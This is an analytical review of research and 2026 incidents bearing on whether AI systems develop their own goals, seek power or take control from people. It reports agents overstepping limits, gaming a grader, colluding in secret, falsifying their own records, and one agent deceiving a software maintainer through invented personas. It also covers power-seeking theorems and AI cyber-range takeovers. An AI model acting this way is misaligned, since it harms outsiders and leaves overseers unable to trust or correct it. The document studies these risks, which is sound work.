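Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals that nobody had assigned. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property." They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked each which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They repeated the questions with the order reversed because some models favor whichever option comes first.

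They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. In this model, the chance that a system chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If *x* is one unit better on average and both variances are 1, the system should choose *x* about 76% of the time.

The model fitted larger systems better. If a system flipped a coin to choose between each pair of outcomes, its preferences would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. In the largest systems, fewer than 1% of sets formed a cycle. The value larger systems placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. In 20 small scenarios with two steps, larger systems tended to value a starting point according to where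 it was likely to lead. This last pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.

Two of the results come closer to agency. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option to which they assigned the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers also asked about futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models tended to dislike these futures more when the reversal was more severe. A system that acted on this attitude would be maintaining its own goals, but Mazeika and colleagues say they have not shown that current models actively resist changes to their values. Choosing a painting is also similar to answering the original questions, and a model can do it in one sentence without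 pursuing a goal over time.

Their basic finding has held up in a later replication. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models in four areas, including animal species and political policies. The fitted rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. But preferences measured this way can depend on wording. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) asked 30 models to choose between short-term and long-term benefits under eight framings. Changing the framing shifted the preference for the long term by more than 20 percentage points in some models and barely at all in others.

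A more direct challenge comes from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026). The researchers had seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, choose between every pair of items within each of four sets of 50. The sets were jokes, people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, American cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. In the dilemmas, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete to save a male executive and the executive to save an old woman, but sacrificed the old woman to save the athlete.

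If a system with a single ranking and the usual kind of random noise picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The seven models broke this rule too often for noise to explain, even when the researchers fixed the wording and the order. Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model contains several consistent rankings, perhaps because it learned from millions of authors who disagreed, and that a given answer draws on one of these rankings. In the moral dilemmas, one ranking was enough to explain the choices of Google's Gemma 4 31B, while explaining those of DeepSeek-R1 14B took nearly five.

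This conflicts with *Utility Engineering* less than it seems to. In the example above, a model that picks A over C 60% of the time breaks the rule but has no cycle in its majority choices, so cycles can be rare while violations are common. The seven models are also fairly small, and Mazeika and colleagues had found less coherence in small models. The explanation in terms of values is hard to apply to OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, which took nearly five rankings to account for but don't seem to involve any moral disagreement. Some of the supposed rankings may be inconsistent pieces of knowledge. Chawla and colleagues also found, in tests on artificial data, that their method becomes less accurate with five rankings, so the highest counts are the least certain.

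### Whether mistakes point in one direction

A system with a stable goal of its own should make mistakes that favor the goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to find out whether the mistakes of current models are systematic or random. They asked models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right answer, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 0 and a model answers 1 half the time and 5 the other half. Its average is 3, so the squared bias is 9. Each answer is 2 away from the average, so the variance is 4. The total error is the sum, 13. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error due to variance the *error-incoherence*, which here is 4/13, or about 31%. A model that always gives the same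 wrong answer has an error-incoherence of zero.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The more a model reasoned or acted before finishing, the larger the random share of its error was. To check whether this was because hard questions take longer, they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The random share was larger in the long attempts, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

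Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but slightly less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks got larger, which suggests that they learned the correct goal before they learned to reach it reliably. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts, but an agent in the world often can't take an action several times and use the average.

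Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The blogger RobertM objected to this in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026). He pointed out that in most of the experiments, coherence stayed the same or improved as models got larger. He also thought the measure had little to do with the ordinary meaning of incoherence. Because it is a ratio, a rock counts as perfectly coherent, while a model with a tiny variance counts as highly incoherent if its bias is even smaller.

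Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even as the model's answers vary less. If a small model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20, its error-incoherence is 50%. If a larger model has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.03, its error-incoherence is 75%. Rising error-incoherence is therefore compatible with the growing time horizons that METR reports.

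One of the researchers replied to RobertM that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that they had studied only whether errors are consistent across repeated samples. He agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, and the current version of the paper uses a narrower term. Sohl-Dickstein, the senior author, defended the general approach, saying he expects measured trends in errors to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. He also said that people would be in a much better position if a model had only the tiny bias in RobertM's example. He is right about this if the bias stays tiny outside the test. But a system that hid its goals during tests would also show little bias there, and RobertM complained that the paper more or less assumes such systems won't exist.

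Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a language model is a system that moves from state to state, and that almost none of the possible systems of this kind optimize anything. RobertM replied, quoting a passage from Claude Opus 4.5, that almost none of them produce grammatical English either. Developers choose systems deliberately rather than at random, and they are working hard to get ones that can finish long tasks.

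The finding about long reasoning may reflect the nature of long arguments rather than anything about the models. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* observes that a short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the available answers, while a long one can make a plausible case for more. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more even if the model were no less steady. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

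Another criticism, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, separates the errors by cause. An agent may lose track of an early instruction, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and do the wrong thing anyway. Only the last looks like a problem with its values. The critic proposes repeating the instruction just before the agent decides, then giving it a chance to ask for information, and seeing which errors remain. He expects few errors to remain, but he has not run the test.

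*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) provides some evidence on errors within a single run, which *The Hot Mess of AI* did not study. In software tasks, a step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% after a right one. In computer-use tasks, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. Some of this gap may exist because hard runs contain more errors of every kind. But the agents also rarely detected their first mistake and usually kept going. A string of consistent errors can therefore come from one unnoticed slip, without a hidden goal. The results also show that current agents often lack the ability to notice a setback and return to the target, on which Soares's argument depends.

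*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* can both be right, since a model may rank outcomes consistently and still carry out its plans erratically, as people do. Neither paper measures whether a model will work toward the outcomes it ranks highest.

### What would reveal a goal of the model's own

Zhou and Ackerman tested this. After measuring each model's preferences, they asked it to write an essay, a grant abstract or a report on a technical failure, or to translate a text from Chinese. They told it that the work was a competition entry and that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if the entry won. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the task and low in the other. Three AI judges then compared the two pieces of writing without knowing which was which.

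Across 8,400 such pairs, excluding ties, the work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not produce better work than a competition with nothing at stake. The models were able to do better, because when the researchers urged them to make an effort, the resulting work won 76.8% of the time. The models did not ignore consequences entirely, since the prospect of a harmful outcome made their work worse, but Zhou and Ackerman had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

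This is good evidence that a model can have a preference ranking without being motivated by it, but it covers only one way a motive could appear. An agent might also express a preference by choosing one action over another, without trying any harder. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and their refusals, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most advanced models.

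A better test of whether a system has its own goal would be to change its assignment and see what stays the same. Initiative alone would not be enough evidence, since the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 were still working on an evaluation that people had given them. Researchers would have to give a system many unrelated jobs, in fresh sessions and for different users, with instructions that never mention the outcome they suspect it wants. Each job would offer some way to promote that outcome by doing the job less well. An assigned goal should disappear when the assignment changes, but a system with its own goal would keep working toward the same outcome, do its assignments less well to achieve it, and find another route when the researchers closed the first.

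## Whether an unsteered system comes into conflict with people

A system like the knot cataloguer could bring its own goal to every job people gave it and still do no harm. The conflict assumption is that a system people fail to steer will act against their vital interests. Discussions of this assumption often fail to distinguish four situations, which differ a good deal in how dangerous they are and in what would prevent them.

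### Error, overstepping, competing aims and disempowerment

Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent order its medicines. The agent misreads a decimal point and orders a tenth of the insulin the wards need. This is an *error* because the agent failed at its own task. A more capable agent would fail less often.

A better agent reads the figures correctly but can't fill the shelves within its budget, so it uses a manager's password to raise the budget. It is still doing the job the hospital gave it, but it has *overstepped* its instructions by using means that the hospital had forbidden, or would have forbidden if anyone had thought of them. More capability can make overstepping worse, because a cleverer agent finds more ways around a rule.

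An agent has *competing aims* if it pursues a goal that people's interests get in the way of, whatever its instructions say. For example, training might so consistently reward an agent that manages drug stocks for keeping shelves full that it comes to value full shelves for their own sake. It could then delay the release of drugs that patients need, and new instructions would not change this aim.

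Finally, an agent acts to *disempower* people when it takes away their ability to stop or correct it, for example by locking the pharmacists out of the ordering system. The conclusion of the one-line argument is that this will happen to humanity as a whole.

Competing aims don't have to lead to disempowerment. Two bakeries on the same street compete for customers, but neither usually tries to destroy the other. Disempowerment can also happen when aims don't compete. The agent that borrowed the password might also lock out the pharmacists if it expected them to cut its budget again. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined a machine whose users ask it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, and which turns the whole planet into computers to pursue exactly that aim.

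The conflict assumption therefore needs a reason why a system that oversteps, or whose aims differ from ours, would then take control from people. Instrumental convergence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom has prominently defended, is supposed to provide one.

### Why most goals favor keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this thesis into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They work with Markov decision processes, simplified worlds with a finite number of states. In each state, the agent can choose among actions, each of which leads to other states with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal agent acts to collect as much reward as possible over time.

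Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with two doors. The left door leads to room A, and the right door leads to a hall from which it can enter room B or room C. It can use only one door and must stay in the room it picks. We don't know its goal, so we treat each room as equally likely to be the best one for it. The robot goes left if A is best and right if B or C is best, so it goes right under two thirds of its possible goals. This holds even though we didn't assume that the robot values having options.

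The theorem replaces the assumption of equal chances with a counting argument. Three rewards, say 10, 5 and 0, can be assigned to the rooms in six orders. Two of these put the 10 in room A, and four put it in B or C. The same is true for any three different numbers. More generally, if the possibilities behind one door include a copy of those behind the other, swapping the rewards between the two copies turns any reward function that favors the smaller side into one that favors the larger side. So among all the rearrangements of a reward function, at least as many favor the larger side as the smaller.

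Room A can also stand for the off switch. A robot that is off stays in one state forever, while a robot that is on might be able to settle in any of a thousand others. If each state is equally likely to be best, 1,000 goals out of 1,001 favor staying on. Turner and colleagues make the same point with the video game Pac-Man. They set aside the game's scoring and consider every way of assigning rewards to its states. Most of these reward functions make it best in the long run to avoid the ghosts, because dying leaves the player on a single game-over screen.

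This result applies to patient agents, which care about their average reward over the long run. An agent that cares only about the next moment would be as likely to go left as right, because it would treat the hall as just another location.

Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as, roughly, the reward an optimal agent could get from that state onward, averaged over its possible goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. By this measure, the right door gives the robot more power, and it is the better choice for most goals.

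Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this is far from showing that AI will overpower people. The theorem covers optimal agents in finite worlds that they can observe completely, and no trained system is like that. They only conjecture that patient agents will gather resources at the expense of others, and write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers anyone else.

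They also point out that designers do not choose reward functions at random. If a company wants its robot to go to room A, on the left, and gives it that goal 95% of the time, the robot will go left at least 95% of the time, however many rooms are behind the other door. A defender of the one-line argument can reply that the company's intentions don't matter because people cannot steer AI. But missing a target is different from aiming at random, since even a poor darts player who rarely hits the bull's-eye hits the board far more often than the ceiling.

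Later work relaxed the requirement that the agent be optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to a wide range of decision procedures that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing a setting, including any that decide by the expected utility of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this to trained systems and predicts that they will tend to seek power for most reward functions, to the extent that they optimize the reward they were trained on.

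That condition fits poorly with MIRI's case. Soares used evolution to argue that training produces creatures that want something other than what they were rewarded for. The theorem may still apply to whatever they want instead, but someone would have to show that training spreads these wants fairly evenly over the possibilities, and counting reward functions can't show that.

### Having power and pursuing it

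J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), grants the assumption that a superintelligent agent's desires are random, but argues that although having power may well be useful to the agent, that doesn't make it rational to pursue power. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop on the way to stockpile advanced technology.

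The robot in the corridor shows how much the costs can matter. Suppose the value of each room is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and going through the right door costs the robot an amount *c*. The share of goals that favor the right door is then

2/3 − *c* + *c*³/3.

With no penalty, 67% of goals favor the right door. With a penalty of 0.2, only about 47% do, so most goals favor the left door even though the right door still leads to more rooms.

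Some people Gallow has talked to think that a superintelligence could acquire power with little sacrifice. He answers that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what an agent wants, so they are guessing about its desires, which we shouldn't do if we accept the orthogonality thesis. This answer is only partly convincing. Whether an agent minds losing an hour depends on its desires, but whether it needs an hour or a year, and how likely it is to fail, depend on its abilities. A more capable agent can therefore expect to lose less of whatever it minds losing.

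Gallow finds that rationality alone makes an agent with randomly chosen desires somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its present desires, and acts that give it more choices later. He argues that these biases are at best weak support for the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. The bias toward preserving desires is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

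According to Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher David Thorstad examined the formal arguments from reinforcement learning research and concluded that they establish neither what their authors claim nor anything else that strongly supports fears of a catastrophe. Tarsney himself considers the theorems limited because they assume that the agent maximizes a sum of rewards collected over time and make substantial assumptions about the situations it will face. They are therefore too narrow to support, on their own, a thesis about nearly all goals in nearly all situations.

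### When a desire for power predicts anything

Tarsney tries to provide that support without either assumption. His agent moves through a decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches a final outcome. He assumes only that the agent maximizes expected utility and that it prefers some outcomes to others, though we know nothing about which.

In this setting, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over the outcomes. When one branch offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. When a branch widens the agent's range in every direction, as money or energy might, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will even accept some small risk to get there. Tarsney thinks this vindicates a good part of the thesis. Survival typically widens an agent's range, because a destroyed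 agent can't affect anything and a surviving one can usually get the same result by doing nothing.

But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that in such cases no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. In a four-outcome version of the example his proof uses, one branch lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving a one-third chance of each of the others. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving a one-sixth chance of each of the rest.

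An agent that is happy with every outcome except one should take the first branch, where it can rule out the bad outcome, because the second branch leaves a one-in-six chance of it. An agent that likes just one outcome should take the second branch, which gives it a one-in-two chance of getting that outcome, compared with one in three on the first. Neither branch gives both agents more power to get what they want, so we can't predict an agent's choice without knowing something about its goals.

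An important exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Whatever an agent wanted, no other position would offer it much more. Tarsney expects most agents to find such power tempting unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a lot to seek it. In a world with many strong parties, where even the strongest cannot hope for anything close to such power, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting behavior.

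The conflict assumption and the power assumption don't require each other, but they are connected, because the more likely an AI is to succeed in taking control, the more goals would give it a reason to try. This also limits what we can learn from weak systems, since an agent that doesn't seek power when it could gain only a little may still have a goal that would give it reason to take a great deal.

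An agent can seek power without disempowering anyone. In one of Tarsney's examples, friends order a pizza together and each is too polite to object to anyone else's choice of toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza and nobody has lost any. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that an AI may want power, but not enough to destroy humanity for it. States also seek power, but they do not obliterate every rival, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people in rival states.

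Gallow and Tarsney have weakened the claim that almost any goal leads to a takeover, but they have not shown that takeovers are improbable. Tarsney says that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. The likelihood of a takeover depends largely on which goals training produces.

### Whether intelligence means the same thing throughout

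The orthogonality thesis implies that we can't count on a very intelligent system to have decent goals. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have questioned whether the argument uses "intelligence" in the same sense here as elsewhere.

In the premise that AI will be smarter than people, "intelligence" has a broad meaning that covers nearly everything we do with our minds, including asking whether our goals are worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis is most plausible for a narrower ability, finding effective means to an end that one never questions. If "intelligence" has the broad meaning throughout the argument, a superintelligence that wanted only paperclips could question that goal and might abandon it. Using the narrow meaning throughout avoids this problem, but makes it less obvious that companies are building something that surpasses people in general.

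A defender can accept the broad meaning and still deny that it supports the objection. The superintelligent spam filter might write a better essay than any philosopher on why killing spammers is wrong, and still not be moved by it. Many people have lost an argument about eating meat and kept eating it. The objection succeeds only if reflection tends to change an agent's goals in ways that are good for people. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motive not to do it. If they are right, the question is whether an AI that produces the right sentences is making such a judgment.

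### How close is close enough

Grace questions a different step, from imperfect goals to disastrous ones. In her list for AI Impacts, she points out that human values vary. People disagree even after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell within this range, a future it shaped would be no worse, on average, than one shaped by another human. The acceptable range may be wider still, because incentives make even fairly nasty people behave tolerably most of the time, though Grace thinks incentives would restrain a very capable AI less.

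The usual answer is that human values are fragile. Yudkowsky has argued that if one thing were left out of an AI's values, such as our dislike of boredom, the AI might fill the future with endless repetitions of the same perfect moment. Grace replies that a face also looks wrong without a nose, but an image generator almost never leaves the nose out. People tend to forget components when they write a list from memory, whereas a system that learns from a lot of data is more likely to get all the components slightly wrong.

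Leaving out something people value can do much more harm than giving it slightly too little weight. Suppose people value food and company, and the value of a future is the square root of the product of the two amounts. If there are 100 units of effort, and each produces one unit of food or company, the best split is 50 and 50, which gives a value of 50. An AI that cares slightly too much about food and splits the effort 60 and 40 achieves a value of about 49, a loss of about 2%. An AI that leaves out company and spends all the effort on food achieves a value of zero.

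Grace's reasoning works best if training brings a system's values near the target, so that more data brings them nearer. She recognizes the main exception, which is the kind of system Sabien worries about. Such a system has unrelated goals and behaves well in training only because that is useful for now. Its values could be any distance from ours, and more data of the same kind would only teach it to imitate ours better. So the danger depends less on how precisely people can specify human values than on whether such deception arises.

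### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, researchers got an unusually detailed record of what AI agents do when a task goes badly. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a benchmark of hacking problems. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

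The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its problems cannot be solved in the intended way. Agents given these problems looked for a way to cheat and soon worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they believed that a grader would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this grader worked. No such grader existed, and OpenAI was not checking the records, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

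Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined at the height of the attack. It found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 66 had a broader interest in gaining credentials or shared computing infrastructure, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. (Most had several motives, and the investigators did not check the sorting in detail.)

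The attack rested on a false belief about the grading, but the main failing was overstepping. The instructions allowed only one way of solving each problem, and many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. Most carried on, but a few held back. One refused to take part, and another talked a fellow agent out of writing to a stranger for access to data, arguing that this would be manipulation. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

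This is some evidence against the hope that a system able to recognize an ethical problem will act on it. It is not a strong test of Müller and Cannon's point, because the agents gave the problem only a sentence or two rather than the kind of reflection that might change a goal.

It is harder to say whether the agents had competing aims. OpenAI wanted to measure what the agents could do, while the agents wanted a passing score, and these aims diverged as soon as cheating became possible. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, to gain information for the others. Concern for their own scores does not explain this. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included some collaboration, so this may be a habit they carried into the wrong setting. But it overrode the assigned task, which is one sign of an aim that does not come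 from the instructions.

Many of the agents sought credentials and infrastructure, which are generally useful, even though they had different problems to solve. This looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale. But nearly all of them were also trying to fool the same grader, so it is much weaker than convergence among agents with unrelated goals.

As for disempowerment, the agents worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions, and some succeeded in small tests. Corrupted records make a system harder for people to correct. But the agents' stated purpose was to deceive the automated grader, and they very rarely reasoned about hiding from humans. Wijk and colleagues found no plan to keep people from shutting the agents down, though they did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of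 the two models that had taken part in the attack, for most of the reading, and they warn that it may have described the agents too charitably.

Cotra, writing for herself on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot." A reader of her post suggested a simpler explanation than hidden motives: the system tries very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator help it do so. If the reader is right, the incident is still a warning, because a much more capable agent that tries equally hard could do far more damage without acquiring an aim of its own.

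### The British test runs

Within weeks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported its own incident. It did so on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted hacking exercises on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the real internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

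In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It pressured the project's maintainer through several invented people, and when someone publicly questioned the code, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm in the outside world, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on a person being alert.

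The two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from one run out of 35, so the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions were among the 43 with Mythos 5, or about one in five. This is not the general rate at which Mythos 5 misbehaves, because most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity, and later agents found and reused what earlier ones had left behind. AISI had also switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking and deliberately given the agents access to the internet.

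AISI explains the behavior as persistence at the assigned task. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls it "genie behavior," which is a good name for overstepping, since a genie does grant the wish. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by leaving the exercise. In others, the agent had everything it needed to solve the problem properly and left anyway. Nobody had told these agents to leave real people alone, because AISI had not thought it necessary. The agents at OpenAI did have a rule about how to solve their problems, so a clearer instruction might help but would probably not be enough.

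AISI does not know to what extent the agent understood that the people it was deceiving were real. If it thought they were characters in the exercise, the deception resulted partly from a mistake about where it was. If it knew they were real, it was willing to deceive people who had nothing to do with its task. AISI found no goal that would have outlasted the exercise, and no agent tried to break out of the isolated environment or attack AISI's own systems.

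Both incidents therefore support a limited version of the conflict assumption, that capable agents will sometimes harm outsiders for the sake of a task, even when nobody wants them to. This is a more ordinary danger than the strange aims that MIRI fears, and developers can reduce it by removing impossible tasks and cutting off internet access. The incidents are weak evidence about whether an agent would try to take control from people permanently, since no agent in either case had a realistic chance of doing so. Tarsney's analysis suggests that whether an agent would try depends on having such a chance.

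### Losing control without an enemy

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future as AI steadily replaces them, even if no AI ever turns against them.

Suppose that every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. A company replaces its accountants because software is cheaper. Later it replaces its managers because its competitors have replaced theirs. A ministry replaces its clerks, and an army replaces its soldiers. Each decision is legal and perhaps sensible. After a few decades, machines do nearly all the work, and most tax revenue comes from the companies that run them.

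Governments have listened to their citizens partly because they needed enough of them to be willing to pay taxes, run offices and fight wars. People who are no longer needed can still vote and protest, but a government that ignores them has less to lose. Oil states offer a rough comparison, since rulers who live on oil revenue have often managed without much public consent. Norway, however, was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can survive when a government no longer depends on its citizens, if they are already strong.

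If the people who own the machines really decide what they do, control has passed to a small group and humanity has not lost it. That could be a terrible outcome, but it is not the one that the one-line argument predicts. Competition could stop owners from deciding. If companies that follow their AI's advice without question regularly beat companies whose directors overrule it, the directors who remain will be those who defer to the AI. Drexler expected this pressure to be weak at the top of an organization, where there is time to think, and whether owners keep control depends a good deal on whether he is right.

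This route to disaster doesn't depend on the conflict assumption, because no system acts against the person who controls it. It could happen even if each system were steered successfully. People would have to become dependent on a process that none of them could reverse alone, and let it continue for years while they could still vote against it. Hanson hoped that law would protect people's property from machines that outcompete them. In this scenario the machines obey the law, but the governments that write it need the people it protects less and less.

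## Whether greater intelligence becomes power

People could lose control of their future gradually without any machine overpowering them, as Kulveit and colleagues describe. Most versions of the one-line argument instead predict a takeover, in which an AI takes control from people trying to keep it. This prediction requires the power assumption, that greater intelligence becomes greater control over events. *Power* here means the ability to bring about an outcome even when other people resist.

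### What power requires besides thought

Suppose an engineer has designed a dam that half the valley opposes. Someone must drill to find out what lies under the riverbed. She needs money, excavators, and a permit that will survive a lawsuit. Her workers and suppliers must trust her to pay them. The concrete takes about four weeks to reach its rated strength. So besides thought, she needs information, money, machines, legal standing, trust and time, and her opponents can try to deny her any of them.

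Intelligence can reduce the need for some resources and help obtain others. A better design uses less concrete, and someone who is good at investing can become rich enough to buy excavators. Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence can secure much of the rest, or secure it quickly, while MIRI thinks a superintelligence could get whatever it lacked. How easily intelligence can secure a resource may be very different for passwords and for power stations.

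### How waiting limits speed

The critics' case is easiest to see in a project that includes some unavoidable waiting. Suppose a company needs 100 weeks to develop a new battery. Its engineers spend 70 weeks on design, calculation and paperwork. For the other 30 weeks they wait while test cells charge and discharge, because they have to find out how fast the cells wear out. If an AI does the 70 weeks of thinking *s* times faster, the project takes

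30 + 70/*s* weeks.

If thinking is ten times faster, the 100-week project takes 37 weeks, which makes it 2.7 times faster overall. At MIRI's figure of ten thousand times faster, it takes just over 30 weeks. Even an AI that thought infinitely fast would still need 30 weeks, so it could make the project at most 100/30, or about 3.3, times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after an engineer who applied it to computers with many processors.

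MIRI replies that a very fast mind would get by with fewer and quicker tests, which would reduce the time spent waiting. Suppose a project takes engineers 100 weeks, 30 of which they spend waiting for ten three-week rounds of tests. Even instant thinking could make the project only about 3.3 times faster. If an AI could learn enough from two rounds, the waiting would fall to six weeks and the limit would rise to about 17 times. An AI that wants control over people has even more freedom, because it can look for whichever route involves the least waiting.

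An AI can also hire people to do what it cannot do itself. People who profit from its work may give it the authority it needs, as when a business owner lets software place orders and sign contracts. The AI would then obtain money, machines and legal standing without taking them from anyone.

Being only 3.3 times faster may be enough to win, since power depends on what the other side can do. By the time a rival has developed one battery at the old speed, the faster company has developed three. But this advantage disappears if the rival has an AI too, which is why Barak and Edelman strongly emphasize people having good tools. We can't learn from the calculation which projects involve little waiting or whether people will cooperate, so we have to look at specific cases.

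### Control of a computer network

An AI can turn thought into control most directly inside a computer network, where it needs no laboratory and can act at its own speed. AISI measures this with *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One of these, The Last Ones, is a company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model finished in six of ten.

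The Last Ones was an easy target. Nobody defended it, AISI had already given the model access to the network, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the range took five months to build, and that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

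In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in a row don't prove that a model always succeeds, but a model with a true success rate below 78% would have such a streak less than one time in twenty. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

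This is good evidence that a more capable model can take control of machines that a less capable one cannot. It is weaker evidence of power, because the defenses were fixed in advance. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. It was also small, with no cloud services and no real users. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work, and a configuration error let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended.

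Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI considers the results a lower bound, since larger budgets and better supporting software might improve them.
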